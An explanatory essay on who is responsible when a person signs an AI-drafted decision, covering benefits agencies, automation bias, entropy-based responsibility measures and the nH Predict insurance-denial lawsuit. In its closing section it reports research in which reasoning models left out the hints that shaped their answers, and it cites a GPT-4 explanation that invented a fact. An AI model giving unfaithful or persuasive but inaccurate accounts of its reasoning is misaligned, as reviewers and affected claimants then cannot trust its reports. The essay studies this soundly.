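# Who makes the decision when an AI recommends and explains it: human responsibility for automated judgements

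## How a person comes to sign a decision an AI has drafted

Government agencies, hospitals, banks and employers increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare decisions about individual people. In decision support, an AI system recommends an outcome and leaves the formal decision to a person, the reviewer, who can accept or reject the recommendation. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, such as a patient, a claimant or a job applicant. The developer is the organisation that builds the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it to decide cases. Many systems now also give reasons for their recommendations, sometimes several paragraphs long. The reviewer still signs the decision, but it is less clear how much of it she makes and what she is responsible for.

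In a hypothetical benefits agency, a caseworker signs decisions on 40 disability-benefit claims a day. For each claim, the agency's AI system recommends granting or refusing it and attaches a 300-word rationale. The recommendation is right in 95% of claims, meaning that it matches what a careful official would decide with the whole file and no time limit.

In an eight-hour day without a break, she has 12 minutes for each claim and 12,000 words of rationales to read. On average, two of the 40 recommendations are wrong, and nothing on the screen shows which. If the errors fall at random, about one day in eight has none. She could sign everything unread and be right 95 per cent of the time. To do better, she has to override some recommendations, i.e. depart from them, and her overrides have to correct more errors than they introduce.

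Nevada is introducing a system similar to the invented caseworker's, though it is less accurate and allows somewhat more time for review. The state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) commissioned a Google tool that goes through the record of an unemployment-benefit appeal, checks the relevant law and drafts a ruling for a human referee to sign. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the contract required a success rate of 90 per cent, with state workers judging what counts as correct. Officials expect the tool to produce a draft in five minutes and a person to review it in 10 to 30 minutes.

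### One claim, from form to appeal

One of her 40 claims is from a 54-year-old former warehouse worker with a damaged spine. He can walk 200 metres on a good day, and he has about two good days a week. The form has a box for distance, so he writes 200 metres. His doctor explains the rest in a letter, which is scanned at the back of the file.

Other people began shaping his result years before he applied. Legislators wrote the test for entitlement. Earlier caseworkers decided thousands of claims, and the developer trained the system on their decisions. The developer's analysts chose which facts the system would use and the score below which it would recommend refusal. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, stress that automation forces analysts to settle the trade-offs in advance, and that nobody can reopen them for each case without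 losing the time the system was meant to save. The analysts also cannot consult everyone who will use the tool, because the agency has not yet hired some of them. The agency's managers bought the system and set the quota of 40.

Then software turns the file into data, and this routine step can do a lot of damage. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a tool that matches the health condition on a benefit application to a central list. The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits* reports that the first version, in use from 2020 to 2024, found the correct match only 35 per cent of the time, because it compared spellings and ignored context. Agents had to correct the rest. The department says the current tool finds the correct match 87 per cent of the time. In the warehouse worker's claim, the software records a walking distance of 200 metres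 but misses the doctor's caveat.

From here on, everything works as designed. The system scores the claim at 0.41, below the threshold of 0.50, and recommends refusing it. A language model, which is software that generates text, writes a 300-word justification for the refusal. The caseworker reads the justification, finds it reasonable and signs the decision.

Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes a program that disability examiners at the US Social Security Administration must use. It takes them through a fixed series of screens and generates the official explanation that judges later read. If the screens have no place for a line of reasoning, the explanation will leave it out, and a court will have no reason to ask why. Talbert reasons from the program's design and does not count affected claims. The effect would presumably be stronger where the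 software also supplies the argument.

The claimant can appeal, but the appeal starts from that record. Higher bodies differ in how freely they can review the decision. Fordham IPLJ's *Speed Accuracy and Risk* (2024) points out that a Nevada district court cannot replace the appeal referee's judgement with its own, so an AI error that the referee signs may be hard to undo. The appeal judge may have AI help too. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that British immigration judges may use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot for case outlines, summaries and decision templates. Under their instructions, they cannot use it for analysis and remain solely responsible for the judgment.

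The people who shaped this one refusal include legislators, former caseworkers, analysts, managers, whoever designed the form, a doctor, the claimant himself, the caseworker and an appeal judge. When many people contribute to an outcome, it becomes hard to establish who was responsible for what, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, recommends a partial remedy called a "responsibility explanation", which tells people who is accountable at each stage of a system's design and use and whom to ask for a human review. The 300 words on the caseworker's screen are about the claimant and include none of this information.

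### Four ways to explain a recommendation

She reads a post-hoc explanation, an account produced after the output that may or may not describe how the system reached it. Such explanations take several forms, and any of them could have accompanied the warehouse worker's claim.

Feature weights list the facts that the system used and how much each one raised or lowered the score. For this claim, the list reads "Walking distance 200 m, −0.14; no specialist appointment in eight months, −0.08; daily prescription painkillers, +0.05." The best-known method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. The weights add up to the difference between this claim's score and the average score. If the average is 0.58 and the other facts contribute nothing, this claim's score is 0.58 − 0.14 − 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.41. The weights explain how the model reached that score, but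 they don't show whether the man can in fact walk 200 metres every day.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the outcome, such as "Had the walking distance been 50 metres, the recommendation would have been to grant." *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the example of a loan applicant on £30,000 who learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. These explanations are short and require no knowledge of how the model works inside, but people can easily read too much into them. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a bank tells an applicant with $4,000 in her account that she needs $14,000. If the model is complex, she can't safely assume that $16,000 would also be enough, or that a small rise in her salary in the meantime would do no harm,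 though she will naturally assume both.

Some explanations cite a similar past case, such as "A claimant aged 51 with the same diagnosis and a walking distance of 180 metres did not qualify." *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driver who did not get the cheapest insurance rate and hears about Claire, an earlier customer with similar habits who had an accident the following year. The paper also describes demographic explanations, which give the outcomes for people of the same age, sex or occupation.

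The last form is the written rationale, which gives the case for the recommendation in prose: "Although the claimant reports persistent pain, a walking distance of 200 metres indicates substantial remaining mobility."

Two properties matter for all of these. A faithful explanation correctly describes what produced the output. A checkable explanation lets the reviewer confirm the recommendation with less work than deciding the case unaided. The weights in the warehouse worker's claim are faithful, because the 200 metres did cause the recommendation to refuse it, but that recommendation is wrong. The caseworker needs the doctor's letter to find that out, and none of the four sample lines would lead her to it.

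### From a few weights to a full argument

Somebody still has to turn weights, counterfactuals and precedents into reasons. These can be hard to read in their original form. *Explingo* (2024) shows one entry from a model of house prices: living area in square feet, 2,090, 16,382.07. The entry gives the feature, its value and its contribution to the predicted price, and a real list may hold dozens of them. Language models made it easy to convert such a list into a readable paragraph. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), describes a more interactive system, TalkToModel, which answers a user's questions about a prediction in conversation.

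In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) gave the language model GPT-4 a description of the data, the prediction and the table of weights, and asked it for a plausible, fluent story about why the model might have predicted as it did. The story had to rest on the largest weights, be at most eight sentences long and end with a summary. They note that the length limit and the summary can make a narrative more persuasive.

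One example printed by Martens and colleagues concerns a man whom a credit model would refuse a loan. According to the data he rents his home, but in GPT-4's story he lives in his own house. The story ends with an interpretation, that the decision underscores the model's emphasis on financial stability. One example is little evidence of how often such errors occur, though Martens and colleagues used the first answer they got rather than picking a good one. Anyone can check the claim about the house against the data, but the remark about financial stability is harder to check. *How good is my story?* (2024) treats assumptions of that sort as a separate measurement problem, because the weights offer nothing to check them against.

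Martens and colleagues also describe a variant in which the language model is not given the weights. It receives only the facts of the case, the meaning of each fact and the prediction. It then explains why another model made that prediction, without any information about how that model reached it. Where one tool reads the documents and drafts both the ruling and the reasons, there may be no table of weights to check the reasons against.

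### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the case of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but their captains thought the Vincennes' Aegis defence system gave its crew information they themselves lacked, so they did not dispute the cruiser's identification. The encyclopedia also uses the term for relying on machines too little. The ICO uses a separate term for distrust, which is clearer.

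Accepting a recommendation from a system that is right 19 times in 20 is not a sign of bias. But if the caseworker reads about the two good days a week in the doctor's letter and signs the refusal anyway because she assumes the system took the letter into account, that is automation bias. The result is over-reliance, which means following a wrong recommendation. Over-reliance can also occur without bias. If she signs without opening the letter because her 12 minutes are up, the quota is enough to explain her signature.

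### Four senses of "responsible"

Is she responsible for the refusal? *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of "responsible", following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. Porter and colleagues suggest defining a cause as a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The caseworker's signature meets this test, since without it the agency would not send the refusal. The software's failure to read the letter also meets it, and the test does not determine which cause is the main one.

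Role responsibility means having a duty related to the outcome. Her duty is to check each recommendation before she signs. Porter and colleagues add that a properly assigned role should be achievable in practice and not conflict with the person's other duties. A duty to examine every file may well fail both conditions when she also has a quota of 40.

Someone who is legally responsible can be sanctioned or made to pay compensation. In a negligence claim, the warehouse worker would have to show that the caseworker owed him a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused his harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. Negligence is an awkward fit for benefits disputes, which mostly belong to public law, an area Porter and colleagues leave out of their analysis. The usual remedy is an appeal against the agency's decision, in which the caseworker faces no sanction and pays no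 compensation.

Finally, moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame. Porter and colleagues distinguish attributing the refusal to her from blaming her for it. The refusal is attributable to her if she helped to cause it, could in practice have done otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. She deserves blame only if she also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. On their account, the AI system can be a cause and can have a task, but it cannot bear moral or legal responsibility because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently.

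### What the explanation was for

Explanations were supposed to keep the caseworker in charge, and there is a good argument that they can. If a recommended refusal rests on "200 metres", she has something to check that a bare "refuse" would not give her, and an official who knows what she is looking for can find a doctor's letter in a minute. The ICO points out that claimants benefit too, because someone who knows the reasons can judge whether they are flawed and build a coherent challenge. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025) gives the most optimistic version of the official hope, in which referees keep full authority and accountability while the tool does the sifting, freeing time for them to consider the credibility of witnesses and the finer points of law. People waiting for money get an answer sooner, and similar cases get similar decisions.

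DETR wrote that document as an award entry, and its claims should be read with that in mind. It presents a cut in turnaround of up to 75 per cent as an early result, but when The Nevada Independent reported later, the agency was still testing the tool on old appeals and the launch was some weeks off. One state senator, Skip Daly, doubted that the tool would save any time. By the agency's own figures, a draft and its review take 15 to 35 minutes, while a referee can finish the simplest appeals unaided in 10. Daly's doubt is about speed, however, and doesn't address the hope that the tool will improve judgement.

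Daly's other objection concerns the effect on people's judgement: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Bellenguez and colleagues argue that recommendations meant to save time encourage people to decide without much questioning, and that a fixed interface discourages exceptions even when the reviewer wants to make one. Experienced staff gradually lose the ability to analyse a case on their own, and new staff never acquire it, a result they call ethical deskilling. Their running example is the planning of delivery routes, so applying their argument to benefits offices is a prediction.

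Conditions in some of those offices make this plausible. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs insist a trained employee decides every disability claim. Congresswoman Nikki Budzinski replied that staff cuts had affected 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and that the department punishes those who miss production standards. The department's inspector general found 8,000 automated decisions or letters in the pension and fiduciary service that left out favourable findings and summarised the evidence incompletely. The DWP addresses the same danger by training staff to check the result and not simply accept it.

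A fuller explanation could strengthen or weaken that check. A caseworker who sees only three weights has to work out for herself whether they justify refusing a man with a damaged spine. The 300-word explanation already contains the weighing, an answer to the obvious objection and a conclusion, so she may have less to decide than any earlier reviewer, even though she has more to read. Experiments can show how the explanation affects her accuracy, but they cannot settle what she would have to contribute for the decision to count as hers.

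## The difference between making a decision and approving one

When people say that the caseworker decided the warehouse worker's claim, they may mean any of four things. They may mean that she had authority under the agency's rules to grant or refuse it, or that her act was a cause of the refusal. They may mean that a different judgement from her would have changed the result. Or they may mean that she had her own reasons for signing, which she reached by weighing the facts of his claim.

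Without software, the four senses of deciding usually apply together. An official who reads a file, concludes that the claimant cannot work and grants the benefit has decided in all four, so there is no need to ask which one people mean. But if she receives a recommendation and its reasons before she opens the file, she can decide in some of these senses and not others.

### Four reviewers

Suppose a reviewer hides the recommendation, spends an hour on the file, concludes that the claimant does not qualify, and only then finds that the system agrees. She decided the claim in every sense, even if she got it wrong, because she would have granted it if the evidence had persuaded her the other way. The difference test concerns her judgement, so she passes it even though a colleague who signed without reading the file would have sent out the same refusal.

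The colleague who signs without reading has the same authority, and her signature is just as much a cause of the result. Whether she made a difference depends on how strictly one applies the test. She could have changed the result, since the agency would have paid if she had read the file and disagreed. But she formed no view of the claim, so the result can't have depended on her view. The strict reading, which requires that it did, is better, because on the loose one anybody with a veto decides everything she fails to stop. Her reason for signing, that the system is usually right, may be sensible, but it applies equally to all 40 claims on her desk and has nothing to do with this claimant.

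The American health insurer Cigna is being sued over a similar practice. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, the complaint alleges that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent 3 million people. If the allegation is true, the doctors had the authority to deny the claims and their approvals caused the denials, but they could not have weighed each claim in a second.

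Another reviewer rolls a 20-sided die for each claim and overrides the recommendation whenever it lands on 1. Her overrides change outcomes, but she has no reasons for them, and what she thinks about the claimant has no effect.

The last reviewer studies every file and overrides the recommendation when she disagrees, but her manager always restores it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, discuss this kind of position as a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which someone has a role but lacks the authority to fulfil it. When she overrides a recommended refusal, the agency still issues it. When she agrees, her signature causes the refusal, but her manager would have issued it even if she had objected. Her reasons are always her own, but when she disagrees, they support a decision that the agency did not take.

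| Reviewer | Authority | Cause of the outcome | Her judgement made a difference | Reasons her own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees after independent study | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agrees unread | Yes | Yes | No, she formed none | No |
| Overrides at random | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Overrides, and the manager reverses it | On paper | No | No | Yes, but for another outcome |

Douer and Meyer describe, then set aside, a formula psychologists use for a person's power over an outcome. Her responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to other people's actions, that would make her action decisive. On a panel of five that votes 3–2, each member of the majority scores 1. If the vote is 5–0, two others would have to switch before one member's vote mattered, so each scores 1/3. At the benefits office, the reviewer who signs unread scores 1, because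 her action is already decisive. The reviewer with the obstructive manager scores 1/2, because she would be decisive if one thing changed, the manager. The formula ranks their power fairly, but it is an odd measure of how much each of them decided, since the reviewer who signs without reading gets the higher score.

The caseworker from the benefits agency is harder to place than any of these four, because she reads the 300-word rationale and finds it convincing. People can make reasons their own even if someone else thought of them first, as when a judge adopts a barrister's argument. But the caseworker has done this only if she would have rejected bad reasons. Suppose the system had instead recommended granting the same claim, with an equally fluent rationale. If she would have signed that too, the original reasons were never hers in any useful sense, however carefully she read them.

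Records of who wrote what will not settle whether a person made a decision or only approved it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper on working with AI, cites research by Kim and colleagues that traces human and AI influence through the turns of a conversation. Their findings suggest that AI may have little influence on the overall direction of a piece of work and more on the small decisions along the way, which users don't always notice. The paper treats such traces as evidence about accountability but argues that they cannot determine who is responsible when an AI-shaped judgement does harm. A log could show that the caseworker kept the rationale open for four minutes and changed nothing, but not whether they agreed after careful thought or weren't paying attention.

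### A number for the human share

Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, measure how far a system's output predicts what finally happens, rather than examining the reviewer's thinking. They use entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. For outcomes with probabilities p, H is the sum of −p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0.

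Douer and Meyer define human causal responsibility for an action Z as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z).

Y₁ to Yₘ are the pieces of information the automated system has gathered, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. The numerator is the uncertainty about the final action, Z, that remains once all of these are known. The ratio is therefore the share of the original uncertainty that the system's variables don't remove. It is 0 if they fully determine the action and 1 if the action is independent of them.

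For a system that sorts cases into two classes and leaves the choice to a person, the formula reduces to H(Z|Y)/H(Z), where Y is the system's classification. In the benefits office, Y is the recommendation and Z is the decision the agency sends. Suppose that grants and refusals are equally common, so H(Z) is 1 bit, and that the caseworker departs from both kinds of recommendation equally often. If she follows 95 per cent of them, then

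H(Z|Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29.

Her share is 0.29. It would be 0.81 if she followed 75 per cent of the recommendations, and 0.08 if she followed 99 per cent. These shares are much higher than the corresponding override rates of 5, 25 and 1 per cent, because rare events are hard to predict and each one adds a lot of uncertainty. A share of 0.29 does not mean that she made 29 per cent of the decisions. On a day of 40 claims, it corresponds to two overrides.

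The model can also predict the human share in advance, for an ideally rational person who knows how good she and the system are. Douer and Meyer measure both abilities by detection sensitivity, which is how far apart the two kinds of case look on average, relative to the spread within each kind. In their example of an automated weapon that classifies targets, the human share falls below 20 per cent once the system's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, and is close to zero beyond three times. The share falls because a rational operator relies on whichever is better at telling the cases apart.

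That result assumes that the person and the system's designers give each kind of error the same weight. In another calculation, the system is three times as sensitive as the operator, but their thresholds for acting differ by more than a factor of ten. The operator's share then rises from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. By analogy, a caseworker who dreads refusing a disabled man should rely less on a system tuned to avoid overpayments, even if it is better than she is at telling valid claims from invalid ones.

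The model also gives the same score whether an operator must authorise each action or can only stop it, because the same information passes from the system and the person to the outcome in both cases. Requiring a signature therefore does not change the score unless it also changes what the reviewer knows or does.

### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared these predictions with what people do. Sixty students played factory inspectors. On each trial they saw a rectangle and had to say whether it represented a defective item or an intact one. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, so length alone was never conclusive. A red or green square showed an automated classifier's judgement of the item. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost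 one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

Each student did 100 trials with a weaker classifier that got 69 per cent of items right and 100 with a stronger one that got 87 per cent right. For half the students, the lengths overlapped so much that they could do only about as well alone as the weaker classifier. The other half could do about as well alone as the stronger one.

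| Student | Classifier | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Weaker | Stronger | 12% | 46% |
| Stronger | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Stronger | Stronger | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were roughly right except when poor judges worked with a good classifier. Those students were predicted to contribute almost nothing, but they contributed nearly half. Douer and Meyer repeated that condition with 30 new students and measured a contribution of 43 per cent. The students overrated their own ability. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square every time, so their larger share was a sign of worse decisions.

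The 30 students also worked with a classifier that was equally sensitive but far more cautious. It caught 99.6 per cent of defective items but also flagged 65 per cent of the intact ones. The model predicted that people would rely on it much less, with a human share of 73 per cent, and the measured share was 85 per cent. Across the six conditions in both experiments, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.98. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because it rests on only six averages, and a correlation can be very high even when one of the predictions is 12 and the result is 46.

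After using each classifier, the students rated statements on a scale from 1 to 7 about how much they had relied on it and how much it had added. Their ratings of their own contribution closely followed the measured share. Those ratings fell from 4.3 with the weaker classifier to 2.5 with the stronger one among the weaker students, and from 4.9 to 3.9 among the stronger students. But in a statistical breakdown, the ratings depended more on how good the students thought the classifier was than on how much they had actually contributed.

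Douer and Meyer call this subjective responsibility, though a person can rely on a tool and still feel answerable for the result. One further item did use the word "responsible". Students rated how far they agreed that a person aided by this system "remains responsible" for the classification. Agreement averaged 5.9 for the weaker classifier. For the stronger one, it averaged 5.0 among the stronger students and 4.3 among the weaker ones, still above the midpoint of 4. So even students who had relied heavily on the classifier tended to think that a person in their position stayed responsible. The students were judging rectangles, and later experiments on felt responsibility use more realistic tasks. The students also learned after every trial whether they had been right, which a benefits caseworker rarely does.

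### What the measure misses

Suppose two caseworkers each override 5 per cent of recommendations, and the system is wrong in 5 per cent of claims. The first overrides exactly the wrong recommendations, so all her decisions are correct. The second rolls the die to decide when to override. She keeps the recommendation in 95 per cent of the claims where the system is right and corrects it in 5 per cent of the claims where it is wrong, so she is correct in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5 per cent of claims. Both caseworkers score 0.29 despite this difference in accuracy.

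This happens because the model includes no random noise between the recommendation and the outcome. Everything the system doesn't determine therefore counts as the person's contribution, even if she chose at random, had a headache or clicked the wrong button. The problem doesn't affect the predictions for an ideally rational person, who never overrides at random, but it does affect any score calculated from real records.

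A reviewer who spends an hour on each file and always reaches the system's conclusion scores 0 on Douer and Meyer's measure, the same as a colleague who signs without reading. Douer and Meyer say openly that they measure the person's *unique* contribution, and she adds nothing unique when she reaches a conclusion the system had already reached. To tell the two reviewers apart, an agency would have to give both a claim that the system gets wrong. A reviewer who reversed every recommendation would also score 0, because the recommendation would still predict her decision perfectly.

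An agency can also count the wrong action. If a reviewer overrides 5 per cent of recommendations and her manager reverses every override, a score based on her choices is 0.29 and a score based on what claimants receive is 0. The second score is the right one for the difference test, but an auditor using her override log would get the first.

The score is therefore an average of how much outcomes vary for reasons other than the system. This makes it a rough indicator for the difference test and no indicator for the reasons test. It also needs a long record of stable behaviour, so it can't be computed for the single refusal that a claimant complains about.

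Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, offer two substitutes for single cases. One compares three sets of probabilities: what a rational person would believe from the system's information alone, from her own information alone, and from both together. Her share is

D(both, system) / [D(both, system) + D(both, own)],

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are.

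Suppose the warehouse worker's chance of qualifying is 20 per cent judging by the system's output alone, and 90 per cent judging by the doctor's letter alone. If the two are independent and half of all claimants qualify, together they give about 69 per cent. With the usual form of the distance, the share of a caseworker who reads the letter is about 0.66, since the combined figure is closer to her 90 per cent than to the system's 20. If she never opens the letter, she has no information of her own and her share is 0. If her own study and the system lead to the same probability, her share is 0.5. This improves on the entropy measure, which gives the same score whether she agrees after careful study or without reading the letter.

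Nobody can observe these probabilities, and the formula assumes that she combined the information perfectly. Douer and Meyer accept that usually only the action is visible, so their other substitute rates the action. It divides e^U for the action she chose by e^U for the best one available, where U is an action's expected value given what she knew. The best action scores 1, an action one unit worse scores 0.37, and one three units worse scores 0.05. A random override of a clearly correct refusal would score low. But the size of a unit is arbitrary, and putting the same values on a scale ten times as large changes 0.37 to 0.00005.

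Both substitutes start from what the person knew when they decided. A caseworker who knows only that the system recommends refusal, and that it is right 95 per cent of the time, acts reasonably by signing. Neither substitute addresses whether she had a duty to open the letter.

### Frances Walter's 16.6 days

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman from Wisconsin, went into a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. Ross and Herman (2023), reporting for the health news site STAT, used records of her case to reconstruct what happened next. She had a Medicare Advantage plan, a privately run, publicly funded alternative to the main American insurance scheme for older people. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired the company naviHealth to manage nursing-home care. NaviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six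 million earlier patients. It estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days.

On day 17 the insurer stopped paying for Walter's care. Medical notes from that month describe her pain as at the top of the scale and say she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6 days and asserted that she had recovered too much to still meet Medicare's criteria. More than a year later, after Walter had spent her life savings, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed thousands of dollars for over three weeks of care.

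The medical director presumably had authority, since the insurer had hired naviHealth to assess coverage, and the director's assertion was very probably a cause of the denial. There is no record of whether the insurer would have kept paying if the director had judged her unfit to leave. Security Health Plan declined to discuss the case, citing privacy law.

The insurer's side does worst on the reasons test. An estimate based on other people's stays can help a nursing home plan, but it is poor evidence that this patient has recovered, because it cannot include what happened to her after the software made it. Staff notes later recorded that she could not push a walker alone. Still, citing the estimate does not prove that the director simply adopted it. The director may have read the whole file, reached a bad conclusion independently and added the estimate as support. In that case, the decision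 was still the director's own.

### Targets for the staff

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020, the year after Walter's denial. The best-known evidence about nH Predict dates from after the purchase, so it cannot explain her case. According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth's 2022 target for its case managers was to keep nursing-home stays within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. For 2023 the limit was less than 1 per cent.

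These targets applied to the combined stays of a case manager's patients, not to each stay separately. If the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them. A case manager could give one patient ten extra days if the other nine left a total of nine days early. Individual stays could in principle vary a lot around the projections, and the human share under the entropy measure could then be sizeable. But the target took away case managers' power to conclude that the algorithm's projections were too low for most of their patients, which a case manager with unusually sick patients would need to do.

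Case managers gathered the records, ran the algorithm and recommended either more care or a denial, but a physician reviewer made the final decision. Former case managers told Ross and Herman that the physicians refused most of their requests for longer stays. In 2021 staff complained that reviewers had cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. Much like the reviewer whose manager reverses her overrides, these case managers had their own reasons, but those reasons had little effect. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late.

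UnitedHealth replied that medical directors make the adverse decisions and base them on Medicare's criteria, not on a tool or a performance goal. NaviHealth added that the 1 per cent target used company-wide data, was one of several measures and did not apply to the care of individual patients. These replies fit the documents better than critics tend to acknowledge. The physicians had the final say, and if they regularly refused case managers' requests, their decisions affected patients.

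But a physician can have the final say and still sign without reading the file. When staff complained about one reviewer who kept overturning their decisions, a supervisor answered that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A senior manager told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of such complaints and that it trains reviewers to read every document. The supervisor's remark concerns one reviewer, so it isn't evidence of what reviewers usually did. But it shows that the company would need to prove its physicians looked at the patient's condition and would have approved more care if the file had supported it.

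Under one training document, case managers faced with a nurse who argued that a patient was not safe to leave were to reply, in part, that the projection already compared the patient with similar people across the country, and to ask why this one would be different. NaviHealth described the document as a way to draw out evidence from nursing homes. That may be true, and asking for evidence is reasonable, but this approach makes the projection the starting position and leaves the nurse to argue against it. Medicare's regulator told Ross and Herman that plans may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay but may not end care on the prediction alone, and that a clinician must first reassess the patient.

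### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The main court case, a proposed class action in federal court in Minnesota, began in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin. After Lokken broke his leg and ankle, UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

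The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate comes from the complaint. The figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed. Only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, according to the complaint, and people with strong cases are more likely to do so. If both figures are accurate, appeals found errors in about 0.18 per cent of denials, and the error rate among the rest is unknown. A high error rate also would not show who had made the decisions, since physicians can make errors on their own.

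In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaces most of the plaintiffs' claims. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that two survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract. They survived because the court can resolve them by reading the insurance documents, so the case depends much more on what UnitedHealthcare promised its members about how it would decide coverage than on how well the algorithm works.

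In March 2026 the parties were still arguing over evidence. The National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports that the court let the plaintiffs obtain documents on how nH Predict works and, in the court's words, "whether it was designed to supplant physician decision-making." The court also ordered UnitedHealth to produce material on its oversight of AI and staff training.

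Accounts of the order differ on some points. The National Law Review reports that the court refused requests for financial data on the purchase of naviHealth and for documents on employee incentives, and that it limited which employees the company must identify. Herman (2026), writing in STAT's newsletter, reports that UnitedHealth has until 30 March to hand over documents about the purchase, the identities of everyone who issued denials, and records of how naviHealth trained and assessed its staff on the tool. The assessment records matter most for the dispute over the 1 per cent target, because they could show whether case managers lost their jobs for missing it.

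## What a detailed explanation does to the person who reads it

A caseworker who finds a 300-word rationale convincing may have learned something about the claim, or she may have read a good argument for a bad decision. She can't easily tell which, because either way she feels she understands the claim.

Extra detail can make an explanation more faithful by describing more of what produced the recommendation, and easier to check by showing the reviewer where to look. It can also make the explanation more persuasive, so the reviewer is more likely to accept the recommendation whether or not it is right.

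In the warehouse worker's claim, an explanation could have one of these properties without the others. A list of 30 feature weights would be more faithful than a list of three, but no more likely to send the caseworker to the doctor's letter. A note such as "Walking distance taken from the claim form; see also the doctor's letter, page 31" would lead her to the error in a minute. The note would work even if the software had found the page in a separate search and the letter had played no part in the score, so it would be checkable without being faithful. A paragraph on how people with spinal injuries often regain their mobility would be neither faithful nor checkable, but it might be the part that convinces her.

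Most of the system's recommendations are right, and a rationale that stops her from overriding a correct grant helps the claimant. But a language model could argue just as fluently for the opposite result, so fluency is very weak evidence that this recommendation is right.

### Stated reasons and real ones

Even careful readers cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful to how the system reached its answer. In Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Ernest Davis compares a system trained on thousands of cat pictures to a person with a gut instinct for cats. People may cite the pointy ears and the tail afterwards, but in his view that doesn't explain why they recognised the animal. The magazine warns that an explanation produced separately may be chosen because it is plausible rather than because it is accurate.

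Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful to its reasoning by changing something the model sees. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Accounts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

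Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may differ. But *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) still treats a language model's written reasoning as an unreliable guide to its computations, and adds that the steps may not even be meaningful.

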